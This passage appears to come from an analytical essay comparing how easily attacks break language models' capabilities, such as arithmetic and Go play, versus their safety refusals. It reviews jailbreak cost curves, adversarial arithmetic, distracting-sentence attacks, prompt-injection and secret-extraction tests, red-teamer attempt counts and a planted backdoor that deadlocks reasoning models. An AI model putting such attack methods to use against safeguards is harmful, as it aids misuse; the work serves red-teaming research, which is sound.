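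ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Effective robustness is acc₂ − β(acc₁), where acc₁ and acc₂ are the model's accuracies on the usual and the new test, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy on the new test that a trend line predicts from acc₁. If a model scores 90 percent on the usual test and 76 percent on the new one, and the trend line predicts 78 percent, its effective robustness is −2 points.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions and fitted a trend line to 78 ordinary models on a log-odds scale. When the new test used new photographs collected in the same way as the originals, accuracy on the original test predicted the new scores almost perfectly. Most techniques meant to make models robust left them on the trend line. Some models trained on much more data scored above it, but only by up to about 2 points.

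A model can also score higher than predicted and still be less accurate than other models. On a test with neighbouring video frames, models trained against adversarial images scored an average of 6.7 points above the trend. But they also tended to be less accurate on the original test, and among models of one common design, the adversarially trained versions scored 8.5 points lower on the new test than the ordinary version.

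The trend needs checking for each new kind of test. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that straight lines fit better on log-odds or probit scales than on a plain accuracy scale, especially when the models' accuracy ranges from very low to very high. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found trends that stayed curved even on a probit scale, in datasets where a misleading cue often accompanies the right answer. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) suggests the good probit fit may be partly luck.

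In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) applied effective robustness to language models, though only for question answering. They compared more than 350 models on a standard set of questions about Wikipedia articles and on 15 other sets, with material ranging from Amazon reviews to school exams in China. Most models trained fully on the standard set showed the same relationship between their scores on it and on the other sets, regardless of their design. Models given only a few examples in the prompt, or none, did better on the other sets than that relationship predicts. The best fully trained model was over 10 points ahead of the best prompted model on the standard set, yet the two did about equally well on the others.

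*Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (2022) also compared language models at equal starting performance, across 14 datasets. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) uses a related method. It replaces the trend line with a second model trained on the new kind of prompt, and measures how much worse the first model performs than the second.

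For current chatbots, it is hard to say what the "usual" test is. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and Balashankar, 2023) showed that using a single usual test is misleading when models have trained on different data. Some models that learn from both images and text had seemed surprisingly robust, but less so once several such tests were taken into account. Scores on the usual test may also predict little about the effect of some perturbations. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), two modes of GPT-5.4 had nearly identical accuracy on clean text, but under simulated keyboard errors the mode that reasons at length lost 14.7 points, the largest loss of any leading model in the study.

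Effective robustness has a bigger flaw as a way to compare safety with capability, because it measures a model against its peers and would hide the general difference that Soares and others claim exists. If every model's refusals collapsed under attack, the trend for refusals would include the collapse, and a typical model would score zero, just as it would on maths. A more useful version would fit the trend on many capability tests and check whether refusals fall below it, but no such version appears to have been published.

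### Effort as the unit

Computer security has long measured protection by the effort needed to break it. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, published in June, applied this idea to jailbreaks. They measure effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. One pass of text through a language model takes approximately

operations ≈ 2 · N · L

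where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and L is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text. They add up the work of the target model, of any model that helps the attacker, and of the judge that decides whether an answer is harmful. A step that needs gradients, which show how changes to the input would affect the output, costs more.

When an attack is limited to λ attempts, risk is the share of trials in which it succeeds, which equals one minus the worst-of-k score with k = λ. Compute is the average number of operations per request, counting only the attempts up to the first success. Plotting risk against compute as λ grows gives a risk-compute curve. Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise the curve with two figures. The first is the compute to 50 percent risk, the average compute at which the attack has succeeded on at least half of the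 requests. The second is average efficiency, which they define as the area under the curve divided by the largest compute value and describe as the risk gained per operation.

They ran three kinds of attack on 200 harmful requests, with up to ten attempts each and ten repetitions of every experiment. One attack uses gradients, one has a second model rewrite the request after each refusal, and one uses stock templates. The table shows results for the gradient and template attacks, with compute in trillions of operations and efficiency in thousandths of risk per trillion operations.

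| Model | Compute to 50% risk: gradients | Templates | Average efficiency: gradients | Templates | Success within ten attempts: gradients | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before chat training | 59.3 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 53.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after learning from example answers | Not reached | 52.4 | 0.5 | 8.9 | 31% | 50% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after training on preferences | 521.2 | 40.9 | 1.0 | 10.4 | 52% | 67% |
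| Tulu 3 8B, after training on checkable tasks | 503.6 | 25.7 | 1.0 | 18.9 | 54% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 8.2 | 25.6 | 59.6 | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 22.8 | 1.3 | 23.0 | 73% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | Not reached | 21.2 | 0.9 | 22.1 | 36% | 86% |
| Qwen3 4B, with extra safety training | 189.0 | 24.5 | 2.1 | 16.0 | 67% | 83% |

The Tulu rows follow one model through its training. It was hardest to break after training on example answers, and by the final stage the cost of breaking it with templates had halved. In the last two rows, extra safety training slightly raised the cost of template attacks and greatly lowered the cost of gradient attacks. With the rewriting attack, the curves for those two models cross, so which model is safer depends on the attacker's budget. The safety-trained model's cost to 50 percent risk also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, and was far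 lower for cybercrime than for harassment. A twofold difference between maths and refusals could therefore come entirely from the choice of harmful requests.

The absolute numbers in this table may be unreliable. The judge has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens per check, so by the formula each check should take about 32 trillion operations. Six of the eight templates are listed with fewer operations than that, even though the method supposedly includes the judge's work. The definition of average efficiency also doesn't match its unit, because dividing an area of risk times operations by operations leaves only risk. Ratios between rows are probably more reliable, provided the same discrepancy affects every row.

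Counting the judge's computation would also distort a comparison with arithmetic. For the smallest Qwen model, the formula gives about 0.25 trillion operations to generate a 250-token answer and 32 trillion to judge it, whereas checking a sum against a known answer takes almost none. A fair comparison should leave marking out of both totals. Otherwise, breaking safety will appear to take a lot of computation simply because recognising harm does.

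### The price of a larger model

Operations are a poor unit for comparing models of different sizes. In the two Qwen2.5 rows, the larger model is about 15 times the size of the smaller one and takes 20 times as many operations to reach 50 percent risk with gradients. If the operations per attempt grow in proportion to model size, size accounts for a factor of 15 and leaves a factor of about 1.3. The larger model did resist better, since attack success fell from 99 to 73 percent, but the operation count greatly exaggerates the improvement.

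Howe and colleagues had the same problem. In their tests, Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers of attack steps, but attacking the larger ones always took more operations. They therefore divided the number of operations in an attack by the number used in the model's original training, which also grows with size.

When one model does both tasks, N is the same for maths and refusals and mostly cancels out of the ratio, which then depends on the number of attempts and the length of the text. Generating a 50-token refusal takes a twentieth as many operations as generating a 1,000-token worked solution, so an attacker could make 20 attempts on the refusal with the operations needed for one on the maths. It is debatable whether that counts as fragility, and testers should report attempts alongside operations. They should also report human time, because an expert might spend an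 afternoon writing a jailbreak that takes almost no operations.

### Cost curves for tasks with known answers

Ehghaghi and colleagues drew their curves only for harmful requests, but Howe and colleagues had already plotted attack success against computation for tasks with known answers. These included spotting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, and deciding which of two words is longer. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of the model's training computation on each message succeeded about half the time.

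Howe and colleagues fitted many of the curves with a straight line that combines two of the units above:

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a · log₁₀(κ) + b

In this formula, ρ is the attack success rate (not effective robustness) and κ is the amount of computation used. Ten times more computation multiplies the odds of success by 10ᵃ, and the attack reaches 50 percent success when κ = 10^(−b/a). Two behaviours of one model could differ both in a, which measures how quickly the odds rise with computation, and in b, which reflects how much computation the attack needs before it starts to work. If their lines cross, which behaviour is more fragile depends on how much computation the attacker uses.

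The researchers turned base models into classifiers for the tasks with known answers and used separate chat models for refusals, so no single model has curves for both. They also adjusted the strength of the attack for each task to keep success rates away from 0 and 100 percent. In their comparison of model sizes, the gradient attack ran for ten rounds on spam and two on word length, so the raw success rates don't show which task was easier to break. Nobody appears to have published such a curve for a chatbot's maths alongside one for its refusals.

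## What happens when capability is attacked

Researchers were looking for text that makes language models give wrong answers years before chatbot jailbreaks existed. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short strings of words that cause errors when added to any input. They had white-box access, so they could read the model's internal numbers and calculate how each change of word would affect the output. They tuned each trigger in a long search on one set of examples, then tested it unchanged on another set, with a single attempt per example.

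Wallace and colleagues cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 percent by adding three unrelated words to the start of each review. They excluded words that express approval or disapproval, so the correct label stayed the same. Accuracy fell as they added more words, from 46 percent with one word to 13 percent with ten.

In another task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, adding a single word cut accuracy from about 90 percent to below 2 percent on three models, including one that was not used in the search for such words. The correct answer is less certain to have stayed the same here, because some of the most damaging words were negations, but a noun from sport worked about as well. For pairs that contradict each other, accuracy fell by only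 8 to 19 points on average. The triggers matched known biases in the training data, where certain words tend to go with certain labels. The models had learned these shortcuts, which would look like skill on an ordinary test with the same biases.

*MathAttack* (2023) applied the idea to mathematical word problems, changing their wording without changing the parts that express the mathematical logic. The paper also includes a set of 300 altered problems, built with manual checking.

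### Adversarial arithmetic

The best-known attack on a simple capability came from Google DeepMind in November 2023. In *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, Freeman, Culp and colleagues asked language models to add two numbers between 1 and 10, and inserted misleading text before the answer. A second language model wrote these texts, some of which imitated step-by-step working, while others were elaborate arguments or plain sophistry. The attackers had only black-box access, meaning they could send text and read the replies but not look inside the model.

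Freeman and colleagues sampled 1,000 attacks for each condition. Their method for generating attacks discards texts that fail against a target model, so some of the search may have happened before the attempt they counted, as it did with Gray Swan's benchmark. The attacks did not change the correct answer. A few of the published examples appeal to an unusual number system, but the sum they give is wrong in that system too.

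Every model tested, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2, got sums wrong under some of the attacks. The Claude models were the most robust, and GPT-4 wrote the most effective attacks. Within the PaLM 2 family, larger models were not clearly more robust. A text that caused an error once usually did so again when the researchers asked the same model again, so these were not the occasional errors that appear when a question is repeated hundreds of times.

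The attackers could also choose which wrong answer a model gave. Models gave the number a text argued for almost as often as they gave any wrong number, and for some attacks every success produced that number. Texts that argued for a larger error tended to succeed more often, although the pattern was noisy. People would probably show the reverse pattern, because 2 + 2 = 12 is easier to recognise as wrong than 2 + 2 = 5.

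Freeman and colleagues then trained a smaller PaLM 2 model to answer correctly despite such texts. This helped, but enlarging the training set from 500 to 30,000 attacks made little difference to the model's performance on new ones. They also wrote five kinds of attack by hand, which nearly always worked on the untrained model. Training made four of them less effective but didn't weaken the fifth, a mock-philosophical argument. When the attack simply repeated a false answer, the untrained model switched to it almost at once, while the trained model switched only after thousands of copies.

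The protection was patchy, though. Changing a few characters at the end of the prompt could undo it, and after about 1,000 training steps the model became much worse at simply copying text. Patching jailbreaks similarly stops the known attacks while some variants still get through, but here the task was single-digit addition, which doesn't involve safety rules.

Researchers have run similar tests on later models. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), OpenAI inserted hostile text into addition, multiplication and harder maths problems. Other work on newer models uses distracting text that doesn't argue for a false answer.

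### Distracting sentences and reasoning models

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) used a method called CatAttack on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model (one that writes out long working before it answers). R1 was slow and expensive to query, so they searched for attacks on a cheaper relative, DeepSeek V3, and then tried those attacks on R1. They too had only black-box access.

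The attack started with 2,000 maths problems, excluded the 382 that V3 already got wrong, and revised each of the rest up to 20 times. V3 gave a wrong answer to altered versions of 574 of the 1,618 remaining problems, or 35 percent, and R1 also got 114 of these altered problems wrong. People then checked the successful attacks by hand. Only 60 percent of the altered problems still meant the same as the original, and in about a fifth of those the model's answer matched the human solution. If these shares hold for all 114, about 55 were real failures. An automatic count of successful attacks on maths can therefore be about as unreliable as an automatic count of harmful answers.

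Rajeev and colleagues picked three sentences from the successful attacks that could go with any problem: a piece of financial advice, a fact about cats, and a question suggesting a wrong number. They added these to 225 problems. According to the first version of their paper, from March 2025, R1's error rate rose from 1.5 to 4.5 percent, and that of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs rose from about 2.8 to 8.0 percent. Rajeev and colleagues conclude that the sentences triple the error rate.

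That conclusion is too strong, because the two sets of figures count errors differently. The higher figures count a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to an error, while the lower ones are error rates for a single attempt. With three independent attempts at each unaltered problem, error rates of 1.5 and 2.8 percent would rise to 4.4 and 8.2 percent. The real figures would probably be lower, since errors cluster on hard problems, but repeated attempts could still account for much of the increase.

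The results for single sentences are better evidence. The three sentences multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0, so the most effective one raised the rate from 1.5 to about 3 percent, or three or four extra wrong answers in 225. If the results follow the order of the paper's examples, the cat sentence had no effect on R1 and raised the smaller model's error rate by only 24 percent, although according to the paper's abstract it more than doubles the chance of an error.

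The attacks may also have changed the correct answer in some cases. In one example, a woman spends $25,000 to open a shop, has expenses of $1,500 a month and recovers her costs in ten months, so her monthly revenue must be $4,000. With the added advice to save at least 20 percent of one's earnings, V3 answered $4,625, which is the revenue she would need if she set aside a fifth of her profit each month. A careful reader might interpret the problem the same way. In another example, the paper gives the model's answer as 171.43 before the attack and 160 after it, but 160 is correct. The cat example is clearer evidence of an error, because the added text about cats was irrelevant to the problem, a question about coin flips, and V3's answer still changed from 7/128, which is correct, to 7/32.

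The sentences also made answers longer. R1's answer was more than one and a half times its original length on 28 percent of the altered problems, and OpenAI's o1's was on 26.4 percent. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that distracting text lowers accuracy and lengthens reasoning more when it resembles the question. Longer distracting text did not lengthen the reasoning, which suggests that the models were treating similar material as useful information.

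More recent attacks on maths performance vary a lot in what the attacker can see. *MSCR* (2025) searched for small changes to maths problems that would mislead twelve models. Within a family, the larger models generally lost less accuracy, unlike the PaLM 2 models in 2023. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (September 2026) used white-box access to find five-token prefixes that make small models fail at school maths. The table lists its result for a small Llama 3.2 model alongside the earlier results, with accuracy converted into error rates.

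| Target and task | Attacker's access and what was added | Errors before | Errors after | Correct answer unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review classifier, positive reviews (2019) | White-box, three words | 13.8% | 70.9% | Yes |
| Sentence-pair classifier, pairs where one sentence follows (2019) | Search on two other models, one word | 9.1% | 99.4% | Doubtful for negations |
| Small Llama 3.2, school maths (2026) | White-box, five tokens | 59.3% | 74.7% | Yes |
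| DeepSeek R1, mixed maths (2025) | Black-box search on another model, best single sentence | 1.5% | 3.0% | Usually |
| Smaller model trained on R1's outputs, mixed maths (2025) | Same search, best single sentence | 2.8% | 5.5% | Usually |

The attacks in this table reduced accuracy much less for a modern reasoning model than for the classifiers of 2019. Progress in robustness may partly explain this, but nobody in the table attacked a strong model with white-box access, so the smaller losses could also come from weaker attackers. The comparison again depends on the unit. R1 lost only 1.5 points, compared with 15.3 for the small Llama, but R1's error rate doubled while Llama's rose by about a quarter.

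The success of an attack on capability can depend on how much access the attacker has to the model. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack meant to keep reasoning models reasoning without ever reaching an answer. With white-box access, the researchers fed a model a specially optimised set of numbers in place of a word. The model then ran to the length limit on all 50 school maths problems they tested, compared with 2 percent of the time normally, although the problems and their correct answers had not changed. The attack stopped working when they replaced the numbers with the nearest real word. To make it work through text, they had to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a secret phrase, in the model itself, so an attacker who could only type would have failed.

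### Is believing a false answer a loss of capability?

A model that answers 5 to 2 + 2 after reading an argument for 5 may still be able to add. Similarly, a pharmacist might dispense ten times the right dose for a child because she trusted a forged doctor's note, even though she can still calculate the right dose. The objection is that the attack reveals only sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user says, or excessive obedience. Freeman and colleagues also connect their attacks to sycophancy, and expect research on reducing it to make the attacks less effective.

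Some of the evidence fits this reading well. If the misleading texts had disrupted the addition itself, the wrong answers should have been scattered over many numbers, but most of them were the number that the text argued for. Training on 500 attacks also worked about as well as training on 30,000, which looks more like learning to disregard something than learning to add. In another experiment, a larger PaLM 2 model revised the small model's answers under instructions to ignore details that contradicted what it knew. This brought the small model almost up to the level of the specially trained one. (That result is weaker evidence, since the larger model could simply have done the sum again.)

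The objection is weaker for the nonsense words from 2019 and the fact about cats, which contain no suggested answer for a model to agree with. R1's response to a geometry problem is harder to classify. R1 found the correct length, 61, when the problem stood alone. When the problem came with a question suggesting an answer of about 175, R1 applied a theorem wrongly, ran into contradictions and settled on 175 as "the closest plausible answer". It took the final number from the hint, but it had already made a mistake in the geometry. One pair of answers isn't enough to tell whether the hint caused that mistake.

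Users also often want a model to rely on the text it is given. *AdversarialCoT* (2026) planted a single misleading document among the material that reasoning models retrieve to answer questions. The document changed the evidence but not the correct answers, and it misled every model tested. Further rounds of refinement made it more effective, with diminishing returns. A model that ignored retrieved documents would resist this attack, but it would be useless for research. For most real work, telling good evidence from bad is part of the capability, so I'd count these failures as losses of capability even when the model could have done the underlying calculation.

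The objection applies equally to jailbreaks, which is another reason not to rely on it when comparing capability with safety. A jailbroken model might well refuse the same request if someone then put it plainly. Anyone who discounts wrong sums because the model could still add should therefore also discount harmful answers because the model could still refuse. Testers can score what a model does under attack or what it can still do without the attack, but they need to use the same rule for capability and safety.

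### Superhuman Go programs

This problem doesn't arise with Go programs, because they don't process text or have a user to agree with. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mostly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo. They had what they call gray-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its internal numbers.

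The researchers' first opponent won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo when KataGo chose its moves without searching ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, and training it took only 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. Whether these wins should count is arguable, because they depend on the scoring rules of computer Go, which differ from the way people usually score a game. So the researchers blocked this strategy and trained a second opponent.

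The second opponent lured KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. It won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman, and 72 percent when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Both opponents made only legal moves under the usual rules, so the aim of the game was unchanged. The second opponent loses to amateurs, so being a better player overall doesn't explain its wins. Human experts learned its strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

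Finding the attack took a lot of computation. Training the second opponent used up to 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, or at most about 2,200 days on a single V100, a data-centre chip. That is roughly a quarter of the chip-days that OpenAI reported for one measured part of its red-teaming of GPT-6 Astra, and the V100 is slower than the chips OpenAI used. Still, hardly anyone has used that much computation to make a capable system make mistakes, and in this case it uncovered a blunder that a beginner can learn to avoid.

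The attack on KataGo defeated its skill at Go, which is superb in ordinary play. KataGo has no safety training, so the failure can't be explained by shallow safety behaviour covering a more robust skill. KataGo is a narrow system that has mostly played copies of itself, so the result doesn't tell us how easily a chatbot's arithmetic breaks. But it does show that very high average capability doesn't guarantee worst-case robustness.

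Defending KataGo has proved difficult, even though Go should be a favourable case because it has few legal moves and the weakness was already known. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, again against attackers with gray-box access. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the ring attack to its training. The resulting program never lost to the original opponent. But after further training, which took 8 percent of the computation used for the defence, that opponent won 92 percent of games with a slight variant of its old strategy. A different opponent used a new strategy that makes KataGo give away two stones for no good reason, and won 91 percent of games at a moderate level of search.

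For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternately training the program against the latest attacker and the attacker against the improved program. The final program beat every attacker from earlier rounds. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the program's computation, still won 81 percent of games when the program searched 512 positions per move. The third defence replaced the program's neural network with a quite different type, but ring attacks beat that too. Because the weakness remained after the network changed, Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from self-play training, in which a program rarely faces opponents that play differently from itself.

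The defences did make attacks harder. When searching 65,536 positions per move, the program from the arms race lost 42 percent of its games to the strongest attacker, and the May 2024 version of KataGo lost 56 percent. The undefended KataGo of 2022 had lost 72 percent even when it searched about 150 times as many positions.

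## The same attacker against arithmetic and against safety rules

Only one study comes close to using the same attackers against arithmetic and against safety rules. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, published by OpenAI in January 2025, tested whether two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, resist attacks better when they reason for longer before answering. The researchers increased inference-time compute, the computation a model spends on this reasoning, in the way OpenAI normally does to improve performance. They did not train the models against the attacks or warn them what to expect.

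They plotted many of the results on a grid. One axis shows how much the model reasons, the other shows the attacker's effort (in tokens, attempts or optimisation steps), and the colour shows the attack success rate. This adds a measure of the defender's effort to the curves that Howe and colleagues drew.

The maths tasks were addition, multiplication and a standard set of harder problems. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. The attacker could write only in a marked part of the prompt, which the model was instructed to ignore. A model that answered 42 therefore broke a rule as well as getting the problem wrong. The researchers regard all of these tasks as tests of compliance with a policy, so the maths results only partly measure capability.

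| Task | Kind of attack | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Many-shot (a long series of bad examples) | Success fell towards zero, sometimes after an initial rise |
| Maths | Attacking program, up to 25 attempts | Success fell |
| Maths | White-box optimisation | Success fell on nearly all tasks, but strong attacks still worked |
| Questions answered from a web page | Planted instructions | Success fell to zero in most settings |
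| Image recognition | Altered images | Success fell somewhat |
| Unambiguous rule-following | Many-shot and attacking program | Success fell, according to the researchers |
| Misuse requests | Fixed set of 35 jailbreaks | Safety score rose almost steadily |
| Misuse requests | Attacking program, up to 25 attempts | Little change, with success after a few attempts |
| Misuse requests | Human testers | Testers needed about twice as many attempts |

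### Maths under attack

Longer many-shot attacks on maths succeeded more often, but for an attack of any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned more. In some cases it rose first. OpenAI's summary of *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* explains that when an attacker wants the correct answer plus one, a model can't give it unless it can solve the problem. At the lowest reasoning effort, some attacks therefore failed because the model lacked the skill to comply, not because it was robust.

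The fall towards zero applies to a fixed attack, and a stronger one can still make a reasoning model's maths fail. In the white-box version, the researchers replaced words with numbers they had optimised directly. With no limit on the size of those numbers, the attack soon succeeded on maths almost every time. More reasoning helped when the size was limited, but an attack with enough of these artificial words still worked well at every level of reasoning effort tested. Ordinary users don't have the access this attack requires.

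The charts for the attacking program may exaggerate the benefit of reasoning. According to their captions, the horizontal axis shows the model's computation over a whole series of attempts, which ends at the first success or after 25 failures. If the axis shows total computation, failed attacks appear further to the right because they involve more attempts. The many-shot charts don't have this problem.

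Image recognition, which is also a capability, improved much less. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, reports that altered images fooled a version of o1 with vision 46 percent of the time to begin with and 39 percent of the time at the highest reasoning level shown. So reasoning does not protect every capability, and its failures are not limited to safety.

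### What forty human testers found

The human tests covered only safety. Forty red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five effort levels, without knowing which level they faced, and tried to get content about sex, illicit behaviour, extremism or self-harm that OpenAI's policies forbid. They collected 20 prompts that worked at each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

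| Effort level | Average attempts per success | Implied success rate per attempt | Prompts from other levels that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 11.0 | 9.1% | 36% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 6.0% | 30% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 6.4% | 21% |
| 4 | 15.9 | 6.3% | 20% |
| 5 (highest) | 22.6 | 4.4% | 19% |

The third column is one divided by the second, which gives the chance of success on each attempt if attempts are independent. A tester with 25 attempts would then succeed about 91 percent of the time at the lowest level and 68 percent at the highest, which is a real improvement but still far from zero. With 20 successes per level, the standard error on the 22.6 figure is around 5 attempts, so the differences among the top four levels could be due to chance.

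Some of the decline in the last column may come from the choice of prompts. The lowest level was tested on prompts that had succeeded against the highest level, while the highest level was tested only on prompts that had succeeded against weaker levels.

The human testers weren't trying to make o1-preview get sums wrong, so the most useful number for comparing safety with capability is missing. If an expert needed 500 attempts to do that, the 22.6 attempts for refusals would look very low, but if an expert needed 15, refusals would be the more robust of the two.

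### Ambiguous rules and a mismatched grader

The attacking program kept succeeding on misuse requests at every effort level. OpenAI's researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the automated grader and the policies the model was following, rather than to a failure of robustness. The program could rewrite each request freely, but the grader compared the model's answer with the original request. Many of the requests were for information with both harmful and harmless uses, so the rewritten version could be one that the policies allowed. The model could then answer it without breaking any rule, and the grader could still count the answer as a success for the attacker if it was relevant to the original request.

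The equivalent in arithmetic would be to let the attacker change 74 + 98 to 73 + 98 and then mark the model wrong for answering 171. The maths attackers could not do this, because they did not control the part of the prompt that contained the problem.

Some evidence supports this explanation. In the many-shot test, the attack succeeded on under 5 percent of misuse requests with their original wording and up to 25 percent after the researchers reworded them. More reasoning didn't seem to help with the reworded requests. When the researchers read the answers, they found many borderline cases, including one where the grader had counted a general account of how people plagiarise as illicit help. They also report that human graders often disagree about misuse, whereas people and the automated grader agreed perfectly on whether planted instructions on a web page had worked.

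The test with fixed jailbreaks gives better evidence. The researchers used 60 requests they had checked against OpenAI's policies, and scored each request by averaging the worst tenth of the model's answers across the 35 jailbreaks. This score is fairly close to a worst case, and it rose almost steadily as the model reasoned more, even though the grader was the same. So reasoning can protect both arithmetic and refusals, at least when the attacker has to keep the original request.

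But the researchers don't report what share of the attacking program's successes were such loopholes. People who know the policies could find out by marking the answers again. The human tests suggest that loopholes don't explain all the successes. In those tests, expert judges decided what counted as a violation and the researchers reviewed the successes for severity, yet the testers still found 20 working prompts at the highest effort level.

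The rule-following task should decide the question, because the attacker could write anything, as with misuse requests, but it was clear whether the model had broken the rule. The researchers include this task among those where reasoning reduced attack success, which supports their explanation. However, they show the results only as coloured charts, without numbers in the text. The test is also internal to OpenAI, and they describe its content only as an unambiguous subset of the company's rules for model behaviour. If those rules have nothing to do with harm, the result shows that a model can keep to a clear rule under attack, but not that it would keep to a clear safety rule.

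The maths tasks and misuse requests differ in where the model finds the rule, as well as in how ambiguous the rule is. In the maths tasks, the rule about ignoring text was in the prompt, while for misuse requests the model had to rely on what it had learned about OpenAI's policies in training. Reasoning might help mainly because the model can reread a rule in the prompt. The researchers say that safe behaviour requires both that a clear rule exists and that the model knows it, and that their work addresses neither requirement. To separate the two explanations, a tester could run the same attack on misuse requests under four conditions, using a clear policy and a vague one, each either included in the prompt or learned only in training.

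The failures on misuse requests would matter even if ambiguity explained all of them. Nobody can write a policy on dangerous information that is as clear as the rules of addition, so attackers may always have more ambiguity to exploit. That would be a real difference between safety and arithmetic, but it would come from the vagueness of the rules and so wouldn't be evidence for Soares's claim.

OpenAI tested only its own models, both from 2024, so the results may not hold for current ones. The tasks also differ in difficulty. Adding two small numbers is trivial for a reasoning model, while people struggle to decide how much detail about a crime is too much. Difficulty mattered even within maths, where the white-box attacks tended to do best when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy. A better comparison would match easy sums with requests that clearly break the rules, and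 hard maths problems with borderline requests.

### Does reasoning help newer models?

Later studies confirm part of the result. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested openly available reasoning models, letting them reason for between 100 and 16,000 tokens. With more reasoning, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35 percent of planted instructions to ignoring about 75 percent. It also kept a secret from users who tried to extract it about 80 percent of the time, up from about 60 percent. More reasoning made little difference on harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused around 70 percent of them throughout.

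Like OpenAI's researchers, Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are ambiguous. But no program rewrote the requests in this test, so an answer couldn't be graded against a different question. The results fit the other explanation at least as well. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement on planted instructions and secrets to prompts that stated the rule explicitly, and they describe no such prompt for harmful requests.

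They also found that the benefit depends on who can see the reasoning. When they looked for violations in the reasoning text instead of the final answer, longer reasoning made every result worse. One model's score against planted instructions fell from about 90 percent to below 20, and scores on harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 percent. More text gives a model more chances to write something harmful. Counting the reasoning makes sense when a user can read dangerous instructions there, but nobody marks a maths answer wrong for a slip the model later corrected. A comparison of safety with maths should mark the working in both or only the final answers in both.

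Other studies dispute that more reasoning reliably helps against jailbreaks. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that raising the effort setting on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did not reliably improve robustness, and *Strong but Brittle* (2025) found that OpenAI's open gpt-oss models were about equally vulnerable at low, medium and high effort. Both used attacks aimed specifically at reasoning models. The OpenAI researchers had also found that an attacker can sometimes get a model to reason less or to waste its reasoning. When a model reasoned for much longer than usual at a given effort setting, the attack was more likely to have succeeded.

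In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest recent evidence for a difference between capability and safety. They gave 15 models 100 harmful requests, first stated openly and then written so that the model had to infer the harmful aim from separate parts of the text. In short prompts, the average safety score was 100 percent for open requests and 52 to 60 percent for inferred ones. In texts of 64,000 tokens, the scores fell to 95 percent for open requests and 40 to 45 percent for inferred ones.

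The models could still work out harmless aims accurately when Fu and colleagues presented them in the same way. So the change of form sharply reduced refusals but left the models' ability to understand requests largely intact, as the asymmetry claim predicts. More reasoning raised refusals but didn't stop the unsafe answers. The size of the drop varied a lot between models. At 64,000 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored between 75 and 82 percent on inferred requests, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored between 2 and 14 percent.

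The harmless requests are a useful control, but they are an easier task because the model only has to work out what the text is asking for. With a harmful request, it must also apply a rule. A closer control would add a rule unrelated to safety, such as "answer in French if the request is about cooking", and check whether models also fail to apply it when they have to infer the topic. If they do, the weakness is in applying rules to inferred requests in general, not just safety rules.

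### Matching how familiar the tasks are

In *Bigger Is Safer* (July 2026), Zhang, Zhang and Liu applied the same perturbation to a task with safety labels and one without. They studied in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from a few labelled examples in the prompt. One task was to label text as safe or unsafe, and the other was to label film reviews as positive or negative. In both, they mislabelled a growing share of the examples and measured how quickly accuracy fell.

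For a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, performance fell by 0.322 per unit increase in the proportion of wrong labels on the safety task and by 0.018 on the reviews, so the decline was 18 times as steep on the safety task. If the decline is linear, mislabelling half of the examples lowers performance by about 16 percentage points on the safety task and less than 1 on the reviews.

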